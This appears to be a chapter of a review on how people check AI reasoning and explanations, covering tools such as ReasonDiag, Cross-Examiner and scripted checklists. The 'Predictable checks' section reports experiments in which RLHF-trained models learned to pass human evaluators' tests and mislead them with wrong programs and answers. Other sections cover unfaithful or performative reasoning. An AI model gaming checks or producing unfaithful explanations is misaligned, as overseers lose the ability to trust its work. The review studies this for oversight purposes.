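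Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to address these complaints. It splits the reasoning text into sentences, and a language model labels each one by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating. The model also identifies which sentences make a checkable claim and which earlier sentences each claim relies on. The tool then searches the web for evidence on factual claims. For logical claims, it translates the sentences into formulas and uses a program called Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

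The reviewer sees the steps along a line, with suspected errors in red and arcs from each one to the later steps it affects. The reviewer can filter the steps by type or show only those scored as important.

One mathematics student used the tool on a calculation with 97 reasoning steps. After some exploration, she concentrated on the plans, results and final answer. A red outline around the answer showed that it relied on an earlier error, so she followed the links back to find it. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit.

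A doctoral student reviewing the model's answer to a question about baseball statistics noticed that it first presented some figures as uncertain and later as established, without any new evidence. The answer also gave facts about the player Roy White but never made the comparison that the question required. An omission like this is easy to miss in a long text because every sentence about the player can be true.

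Chen and colleagues tested error detection on 13 reasoning texts in which human annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag found about 80 per cent of the errors, but only about 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, prompted to give a yes or no for each sentence, found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

The false alarms are partly deliberate. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if the web evidence is conflicting or absent, and a deduction if it rests on an unstated assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that dismissing a false flag takes less effort than searching the whole text for an error the tool missed. Their argument is reasonable as long as reviewers investigate the flags, since about seven in ten are wrong.

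Sixteen people then used the tool on two cases and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues say it helped more than reading plain text would have, but they describe no comparison in which participants reviewed plain text. The ratings show that people liked the tool but don't measure whether they found more errors with it.

### Missing what they wanted to see

In a 2018 experiment described in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues recorded the choices ten pairs of students made as they assessed an AI player in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which opponents build bases and armies. The player was actually a human professional, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough, but participants generally believed it was an AI. Each pair watched a 16-minute recording that they could pause, rewind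 and explore, and wrote down the events they considered critical to the outcome.

Eight of the ten pairs listed the construction of new bases among those events. One of these pairs recorded earlier and later constructions but missed the one in between, which they would probably have wanted to include. Other participants realised only afterwards that the player had started or cancelled a building.

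Penney and colleagues explain this with information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. People estimate what they will find in a place and how much effort it will take to get there, and the cues they rely on can mislead them. Early in the game, when there was little to see, four pairs stopped for an average of 90 seconds to study individual objects. Later, when there were 50 units of the same kind, participants paid them much less attention. Some followed one part of the action and ignored the rest. Others kept rewinding, and the slowest pair took 61 minutes.

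The pairs asked each other 202 questions. Of these, 148 were about what was happening, and 21 were about why the player had or had not done something. Two of the pairs asked 140 of the questions, so the proportions mostly reflect four people. Participants asked about half of the "why" questions when they saw something unexpected or did not see something they had expected. Two pairs described the play as standard and asked no "why" questions. Some ChatGPT users similarly waited for a strange answer before checking.

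Reasoning text does not change while someone reads it, so a reviewer who misses a step can go back, though this takes time. But both kinds of reviewer have more places to look than they can cover. A reviewer with time to check only two of 97 steps may use both checks on the opening. Nobody has measured whether reviewers of explanations do this.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

Reviewers with limited time could check the steps that the others depend on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify those steps by reading.

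Researchers tested which steps of a reasoning text mattered by removing them one at a time. They treated each sentence as a step and chose one as the target. They then removed one earlier step, kept the others, and had the model write the target step again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the removed step.

In symbols, let M be the model, q the question, and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the steps before the target sₜ. The target depends on an earlier step s꜀ if

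M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where each side stands for the next sentence that the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Levy and colleagues did not test the step immediately before the target, because a model that has just lost its last sentence will simply write it again.

Levy and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so any change had to come from the deletion, not random variation. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. They counted scores of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out those in between. They reviewed 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the scoring on all 200.

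Levy and colleagues made 50 multiple-choice questions from the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B produced for 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target step and offered four earlier steps, only one of which affected the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without that earlier step. The 80 participants had degrees and spoke English as their first language, and those who scored in the top half earned a bonus.

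On average, participants chose the right step 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best score was 48 per cent. Participants with a technical background did no better than the rest, and neither did those who used AI often or expected to do well. Spending longer on a question did not help either.

The average combines participants' scores of 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's. They would have scored about 25 per cent on Qwen3's text by guessing, so their expectations seem to have led them to the wrong steps.

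Combining people's judgements helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same step. That step was right on ten of the 25 (40 per cent), compared with the six or so expected from guessing. The abstract gives 42 per cent, but that is impossible with 25 questions, since ten right answers make 40 per cent and eleven make 44. The body of the paper gives 40 per cent throughout, both for these 25 questions and for the most popular choice across all 50, so 40 is the better figure.

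Three of the questions on which participants largely agreed show where their choices matched the deletion test and where they did not.

| Target step | Most popular choice | Step whose removal changed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Dance class: "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." |
| Sheep: "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
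| Glasses: "Wait, is that right?" | A discounted glass costs 60% of 5 dollars, or 3 dollars. | "Okay, let's see." |

In the sheep problem, the popular choice makes sense because the calculation uses the fact about Charleston. But that fact also appears in the question and again just before the target, so the model might not need one of the mentions.

In the glasses problem, the model worked out a total and then wrote a sentence questioning it. When the researchers removed "Okay, let's see." from the beginning of the text, the model went on to state the total instead of questioning it. A reader has no obvious reason to connect the opening sentence with the later one.

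These cases also show the limits of the test. It deletes one sentence at a time, so if two sentences supply the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them. The test also measures what influences the model's next sentence, which is different from what makes an argument valid. A reviewer checking the price of the glasses needs to confirm that 60 per cent of 5 dollars is 3 dollars, but can ignore "Okay, let's see."

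The 29 per cent figure concerns causal relevance, one of the conditions for faithfulness that Barez and colleagues set out. It does not measure how well people find logical errors. A reviewer can follow an argument and still be wrong about which parts of it influenced the model.

The same distinction applies to ReasonDiag, which uses a language model to link each step to the premises it appears to rely on, based on the text. Reviewers can use these links to trace how a logical error spreads, as the mathematics student did, but the links don't establish that removing a premise would have changed what the model under review wrote next.

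The experiment covered only two models, both from 2025, and its arithmetic problems were so easy that both models solved all of them. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other domains, but the written steps might have more influence, or more predictable influence, on problems that a model cannot solve without them.

Reviewers who can edit a model's reasoning could run the deletion test themselves instead of guessing, but the number of tests grows quickly with the length of the text. A text with n steps has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs to test, or 171 for 20 steps and 4,560 for the 97-step calculation. Testing only which steps affect the final answer would take about one run per step. Many reviewers could not run even this smaller set of tests, because products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide the intermediate steps.

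### Steps written after the model has settled

A step may also have no effect because the model has already settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such steps in nine openly available models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state into probabilities for possible words. They counted the model as committed if the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet.

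The internal measure and the text matched at 61.9 per cent of steps on average. The rate depended heavily on the task, ranging from 4 per cent for one model on planning problems to 92 per cent for another on questions requiring specialised knowledge.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches they detected into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0 per cent of the mismatches, the internal measure barely moved while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. This figure excludes steps where the measure and the text agreed, so it is not the share of all steps that come after the model has settled.

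They then tested whether these steps contributed to the answer. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. When they cut the reasoning short, stopping at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than stopping at a random step. That may be partly because a model that has settled on an answer has already written most of the reasoning it needs, so the replacement test is easier to interpret.

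Because the method tracks only the correct answer, it cannot show reviewers when a model has settled on a wrong one. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

Readers may not be able to spot these steps from the text. Li and colleagues gave three language models only the reasoning and asked them to classify the mismatches. The models largely agreed, but in 82 per cent of cases they chose a different category from the one suggested by the internal measurements. As with Levy and colleagues' participants, agreement did not guarantee accuracy. A model might sometimes repeat itself after it has settled on an answer, although one of Chen and colleagues' participants read repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

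Reviewers can use the steps a model writes after settling on an answer to check whether the answer is right, but those steps are poor evidence of how the model arrived at it. A valid proof, for example, is still valid if the model chose its answer before writing the proof.

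## Scripted questions and checklists

Reviewers who choose their own checks tend to follow what looks odd. With a script, every reviewer carries out the same checks instead.

### Building a script

Whoever writes a script has to decide which faults to look for, which question would expose each one, what order to ask the questions in, and which results count as a pass.

In an invented example, a passenger asks a rail company's chatbot whether she can claim compensation for a late train, and adds that she assumes she can't. The chatbot answers: (1) the train was due at 14:10 and arrived at 15:02; (2) it was 52 minutes late; (3) the company's policy is to pay for delays of 60 minutes or more; (4) so she can't claim. A staff member reviews the answer using a script with one item for each of the five faults introduced earlier.

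| Fault | Item | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Before reading the explanation, look up the train and the policy and decide the claim. | The two answers agree |
| Wrong step | Recalculate every figure. | Every figure is right |
| Misused source | Open the policy and find the sentence that states the rule. | The sentence gives the same threshold |
| Omitted factor | Delete the passenger's opinion and run the question five times. | At least four answers are "no" |
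| Rule not followed | Change the arrival time to 15:12 and run the question five times. | At least four answers are "yes" |

The first item has to stay at the top because a reviewer who has already read a fluent argument for "no" may find it harder to decide independently. The others can run from least to most effort.

The last item is useful because a model that applies the 60-minute rule will switch to "yes", while a model that tends to refuse claims will probably keep answering "no". An item such as "Does the explanation give a clear reason for its conclusion?" would be less useful, because any fluent model would pass it. The four steps would pass even if the real threshold were 30 minutes or the chatbot had simply agreed with the passenger.

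The pass rule matters more as the list grows. Suppose each item wrongly fails a sound explanation 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If one failure is enough to reject an explanation, a script with k items rejects a sound one with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23 per cent for five items and 64 per cent for twenty. Requiring two failures lowers the figure for twenty items to 26 per cent. But an explanation with a fault that only one item can detect will then pass 38 per cent of the time, even if that item always catches it. It may be better to treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely.

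### CheckList

Researchers were writing scripts to test language models before today's chatbots existed. In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that the usual measure, accuracy on examples held back from training, often overstates how well models perform. Their alternative, CheckList, adapts an approach from software engineering. It pairs linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, with types of test in a grid, and includes software that generates many test cases for each combination.

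*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises the grid's three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, as when the rail reviewer deletes the passenger's opinion. A directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way, such as the later arrival time.

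Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList in two user studies. In one, the team responsible for a commercial model that classified text as positive or negative found new bugs, even after extensive earlier testing. In the other, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These were specialists testing a model on many inputs, so the results do not show that a script helps someone judge a single explanation. Rothe and colleagues found that people recognise good questions more easily than they think of them, and the CheckList results suggest that a grid can help with this, because its empty cells prompt people to think of tests they might otherwise miss.

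Later researchers have applied the same types of test to explanations, though they may not have taken the tests from CheckList. Arcuschin and colleagues in effect ran a directional test when they swapped place names, and Karvonen and colleagues in effect ran an invariance test when they reordered a list of television shows.

### After-Action Review for AI

The main human experiment on scripted review used a procedure that the US Army devised for debriefing soldiers. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted it for people assessing an AI system's decisions. After-Action Review for AI has seven steps:

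1. A facilitator explains the setting.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI system is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer identifies what did happen.
5. The reviewer describes why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down what to learn from that decision.
7. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

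The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched an AI system lose a simplified game of StarCraft II. A coin toss assigned each participant to the review group (33 people) or a comparison group (32). Both groups had the same tutorial and saw the same explanation, a diagram showing some of the moves the system had considered, the positions it predicted would follow, and its estimated chances of winning. The game paused at two decisions, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes at each to mark problems in the diagram.

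Everyone predicted the system's move before seeing it. Afterwards, the comparison group described only what the system had done, while the review group also explained why they thought it had done it and what they would change. For each problem they marked, the review group answered questions about what was wrong, why, and what should change, and could add a label. The review group had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

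The diagrams contained ten faults, five for each decision. In one, the system predicted that its opponent would have two immortals, a type of unit, although the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per round. In another, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules do not allow. The faults had arisen naturally, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine of them because people in trial runs had rarely spotted the subtle ones. Participants earned up to one point for locating each fault and another for describing it.

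| Average per participant | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the available points earned) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (points earned as a share of the most that many reports could earn) | 18% | 12% |

More people in the review group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in probability. The review group's average recall was about three times the comparison group's.

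Even with the script, participants missed more than three-quarters of the available points. On average, participants in the review group made 13.2 reports and earned the equivalent of 2.3 fully identified faults. Some of the other reports repeated a fault the participant had already found, and some may have described real weaknesses that were not among the ten. The experiment cannot show how often a script leads people to reject sound explanations, because every diagram contained faults and participants knew the system would lose.

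The review group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The experiment does not separate the effects of the questions, the labels and the row-by-row order. Participants who labelled problems with concepts from the game, AI or arithmetic tended to score higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54), but this may be because more capable participants wrote better labels.

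The script asked the same general questions about every decision and did not name any faults to look for, so the result supports working through an explanation in a set way more than it supports using a checklist of specific faults. The participants were also looking for bad predictions in a diagram of the system's own search, and did not have to judge whether a written explanation was faithful.

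### Questions for reflection

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, provide material for a longer script. They wrote for professionals who use software that recommends decisions, such as a doctor choosing a treatment. The professional, not the software, answers the questions. Fischer and colleagues combined a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to probe students' thinking, with a bank of more than 50 questions that people commonly ask about AI systems. They arrived at ten types, which fall roughly into three groups:

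- **Data:** the details of the case, the relevance of the data behind the recommendation, and the limits of the dataset used to build the system.
- **Recommendation:** whether it follows from the data, what the alternatives are, and how the system behaves near its thresholds.
- **Decision:** the professional's own assumptions, the preferences of the people affected, the consequences, and smaller changes that might make a good outcome more likely.

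Some of these questions could expose a faulty explanation. Asking whether a diagnosis follows from a symptom makes the doctor work through that step themselves. If a system uses an age threshold of 50, a doctor with a 48-year-old patient has reason to recheck its recommendation, and could see what it recommends for an otherwise identical 51-year-old. Questions about preferences and consequences may improve the decision, but a reviewer could answer them well without noticing that the explanation was false.

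Fischer and colleagues have not tested whether their taxonomy helps people detect faults or changes their decisions. They showed it to an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher, who saw no obvious gaps, and discussed it with three education researchers and at a laboratory meeting of 12 people. These people thought the questions were relevant. Fischer and colleagues also say that professionals should not use the taxonomy to assess a system's performance, because that would unfairly shift responsibility away from developers and regulators.

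Danry and colleagues found that people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question, such as "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" Cabitza and colleagues showed physicians evidence for and against a decision, which barely improved the accuracy of their diagnoses but made them more confident in their final decisions. Reflective questions could have the same effect, so a reviewer's feeling that they checked carefully is not enough to show that the questions work.

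### Benefits of a fixed list

A script makes reviewers look at things they might otherwise skip. In Khanna and colleagues' study, some of the review group found the one fault that the researchers had not exaggerated, but nobody in the comparison group did. The system had predicted one marine fewer in one of three positions that should have matched, so participants had to compare all three to notice the fault.

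A script also makes reviewers easier to compare. Two members of the rail company's staff who choose their own checks may disagree only because one opened the policy and the other didn't. With a shared script, the company can compare their hit rates and see which items fail most often. Reviewers may still differ in how well they carry out the checks. Recall varied more from person to person in Khanna and colleagues' review group (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points) than in the comparison group (about 10), although most of the comparison group scored so low that they had little room to differ.

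Fixing the questions in advance also gives some protection against asking only what would confirm the explanation, because a persuasive argument cannot influence questions that are already written. This is useful because few people whose queries favour their existing beliefs write them that way deliberately, as Leung and Urminsky found. But whoever writes the script has expectations too. A rail company worried about paying too many claims might write items that test only the chatbot's "yes" answers, and so miss wrongful refusals. The example script guards against this by including one altered question that should get a "no" and another that should get a "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer will fail one of them.

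### Missing items and rote answers

A reviewer who follows a script can easily miss a fault that its author did not foresee. Suppose the rail company's policy sets a 60-minute threshold on one page and a 30-minute threshold for certain routes on another. A reviewer who follows the third item will find the 60-minute threshold, see that it matches the explanation, and record a pass. A reviewer who follows the first item would catch the mistake only if they read far enough to find the exception.

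Omissions are particularly hard to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Because the reviewers were AI systems, the experiment is only indirect evidence about people using checklists. Still, a deleted sentence leaves nothing on the page to arouse suspicion. A checklist item such as "Does the paper report how many participants dropped out?" would catch that omission, but only if someone thought to include it.

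Reviewers can also complete a script without thinking. Participants in Khanna and colleagues' experiment wrote more than 30 labels without trying to describe a problem, including "abc" and "bored". That was in a single two-hour session, and a reviewer filling in the same form for the hundredth time may take even less care. The experts Fischer and colleagues consulted warned that questions should help and not irritate. An item that asks the reviewer to copy out the relevant sentence of the policy is probably harder to answer without thinking than a tick box, but it takes longer.

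### Predictable checks

If developers train a model on the results of a fixed set of checks, the model may learn to pass them without getting better at the task. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's outputs, developers build an automatic score that imitates those ratings, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

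Wen and colleagues first watched how people checked computer programs written by a model. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded a small model (7 billion parameters) whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

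Ten students with Python programming experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. In a separate task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. For that task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies.

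| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes.

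Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program often failed the first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. Passing a simple test had therefore become weaker evidence that a program was correct. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

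A later attempt to reproduce the work weakens part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

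Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

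In a reply published with the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting off long text is common in training. They say they withheld the passages to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The programming result is more relevant to scripts, and the critique weakens it less. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged denser code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

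Wen and colleagues deliberately built a reward that resembled the evaluators' checks. A hospital's private script would affect a model this way only if the results reached the developer and influenced later training. But the hospital could cause a milder version of the problem itself by adjusting its instructions to the model until the explanations passed.

### Changing the script

An organisation could make its script less predictable by rotating the items, adding new ones after each incident, or drawing some at random from a longer list. No study has compared these policies for reviewing AI explanations, but the programming experiment gives some indication of what might work.

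Rotating similar items may achieve little. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests even though the model had never seen them, apparently because training had rewarded it for passing the same kind of simple test. For the rail company, changing an arrival time from 15:12 to 15:14 would be a similarly small change. Asking about a cancelled train, or a journey with two delayed connections, would test something different. CheckList's grid could help because it separates new kinds of test from new examples of an old kind.

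The evidence for extending a script is somewhat better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, which for programs meant passing every test, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. That reward covered much more than two easy tests, but it was used in training, and the evaluators did not receive a longer checklist. Each extra item also takes a reviewer time and adds false alarms, and an item written after an incident mainly guards against the same incident happening again.

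An organisation can keep a long list of checks and use a random selection of them on each explanation, but reviewers will still miss any fault that no check on the list covers.

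## Follow-up questions adapted to the explanation

Questions written in advance cannot cover a rule that appears only in the explanation under review. A reviewer who reads the explanation first can work out how it implies the model will behave on other inputs, then run the model on those inputs. The reviewer can also question the model in conversation, basing each question on the last reply. Researchers have largely automated the derivation of predictions from explanations. Most of the evidence on questioning models in conversation comes from experiments in which human judges had to decide which of two answers was right.

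### From an explanation to a prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example from GPT-4. (They are a different team from the developers of ReasonDiag.) Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reviewer could test that explanation in four steps:

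1. Extract the rule: food made from pork is hard to find in Casablanca.
2. Change the input so that the rule still applies, for example by asking about pork belly.
3. Write down the answer that the rule predicts, which is yes.
4. Put the new question to the model in a fresh chat and compare.

GPT-4 answered no. A reviewer who had looked up Moroccan eating habits would have confirmed the explanation and missed the contradiction. The test shows that the stated rule does not predict the model's answers, but it does not show what does predict them.

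The fresh chat matters because the model's input in the original chat includes its explanation. The model may apply a rule in the original chat only because its explanation contains that rule.

The choice of new input determines how much the test can reveal. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. Asking about sparrows is a positive test, since the rule predicts a yes, but the model will answer yes whether or not it uses the rule. Asking about penguins is also a positive test, but it is diagnostic because a model relying on ordinary knowledge would answer no.

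When a model writes a longer text, a reviewer can predict a feature of the output but not its exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. If the model then summarizes an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the summary should mention the ceremony.

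A prediction can also fail because of a gap in the model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would expect it to answer that pigs can, but if it wrongly classified pigs as non-omnivores, it would answer no while still following its rule. Asking "Are pigs omnivores?" would distinguish this error from a failure to follow the rule. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues told people to rely on their own knowledge because probing the model's knowledge for every question would have taken too long.

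### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues turned this procedure into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to altered questions. Language models write the altered questions. People then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and discard the questions where it does not. Two scores describe the rest:

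precision = correct predictions / all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring very common words.

For example, the rule that all birds can fly could be tested with five invented questions about whether sparrows, pigeons, hawks, penguins and ostriches can fly. Under the rule, the answer to each is yes. If the model answers yes to the first three and no to the others, precision is 60 per cent. Any two of the questions share one word ("fly") out of three, so their similarity is 1/3, and generality, which is one minus similarity, is 0.67.

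If the questions were about robins and gulls instead of penguins and ostriches, precision would rise to 100 per cent and generality would stay at 0.67, although the model would follow the rule no better than before. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule unless the questions include hard cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which questions the generating model produces.

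They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision ranged from 77 to 84 per cent. On a task where the model picked which of two replies people would prefer, it ranged from 85 to 93 per cent, with GPT-4 standing in for the human predictors. Reasoning text written before the answer was no better a guide than a justification written afterwards. The two differed by only about one percentage point on each task, in opposite directions. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which did better on which task.)

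Chen and colleagues tested whether bad explanations would score lower on the measure by having the models generate explanations supporting the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38), but their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), so an explanation's plausibility was almost no guide to whether it predicted the model's behaviour.

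### Whether the explanation helps at all

A precision of 80 per cent does not show that the explanation helped. In the bird example, someone who knew about birds and ignored the explanation would have predicted all five answers correctly. Believing the explanation would have lowered their accuracy to 60 per cent.

Newer experiments therefore ask for two predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the altered input x′. It then sees the same material with the explanation e added:

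without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation's contribution is the gain in accuracy from one phase to the next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with both human users and language models as predictors.

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with five language models as predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each predicted how a Qwen model would respond to altered prompts. The predictors did no better with explanations from either the large or the small Qwen model than with the transcript alone.

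Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and those claims were often wrong. A specific claim is harmful to a reviewer who takes it on trust, but it is still useful to one who can run the model, because one run may be enough to test it.

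The result may not hold for every kind of task. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and contrast this with Mayne and colleagues' work on models that classify data in tables.

### Cross-Examiner

Deriving follow-up questions by hand takes time. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that derives them automatically from only the text of the original question, the answer and the explanation. Its example comes from BBQ, a set of questions that tests models for social bias. At a charity dinner, a Jewish guest was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers about their cause. The model was asked who was giving. It replied that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and concluded that the answer was the Sikh guest.

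Cross-Examiner works in four steps:

1. It breaks the question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Sikh person / was / giving information".
2. It looks for useful patterns among them. Its top priority is a chain, in which the question links one of the possible answers to something and the explanation makes a further statement about that thing. Next comes a pair of statements about the same possible answer, one from the question and one from the explanation. Failing those, it uses a single statement.
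3. A language model turns the pattern into a yes-or-no question. The pattern, along with any negation, determines the expected answer.
4. It compares the model's reply with the expected answer and reports any mismatch as an inconsistency.

| Pattern | Follow-up question (shortened) | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | If the Jewish guest was donating items, were they giving items? | Yes |
| Pair | Is the Sikh guest's handing out of flyers the same as giving information? | Yes |
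| Single statement, from the explanation | Is donating items giving? | No |
| Single statement, from the question | Is a Sikh guest who hands out flyers giving? | Yes |

The expected answer to the chain question treats donating as giving, but the expected answer to the question from the explanation does not. The model cannot sensibly give both answers, because its explanation counts the Jewish guest as giving and its answer leaves that guest out. Villa and colleagues say their system cannot detect a mismatch between an explanation and the answer it accompanies, though a person could have found this one by reading the reply.

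To test the system, the researchers had an older model, Flan-UL2, answer and explain 20 BBQ questions. They tried 18 versions of Cross-Examiner, varying the language model, the method of extracting statements and the number of questions per explanation. For comparison, they simply prompted a language model to write follow-up questions and expected answers, as Chen and colleagues had done. Three people scored each question from 0 to 4. A question earned full marks if it was coherent, could be answered yes or no, could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer.

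| | Best Cross-Examiner version | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions requested | 40 | 60 |
| Full marks from at least two people | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| Other questions produced | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| No usable output | 30.0% | 6.7% |

With so few questions, the gap between 45.0 and 38.3 per cent could easily be chance, and Villa and colleagues picked the higher figure from twice as many versions. Averaged across all versions, which is a fairer comparison, about 31 per cent of Cross-Examiner's questions earned full marks, against 20 per cent for the prompted models. Cross-Examiner also wrote fewer poor questions because it often wrote no question. That is a reasonable trade-off, since software can detect a missing question much more easily than a bad one.

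Asking the system for two questions per explanation instead of one produced more questions that earned full marks, but asking for a third did not add to them. On average, 37.5 per cent of questions earned full marks when the system wrote one per explanation, 32.5 per cent when it wrote two and 21.7 per cent when it wrote three. That is 0.65 full-mark questions per explanation for both two and three. Explanations with more sentences tended to yield better questions, though the longest had only four sentences.

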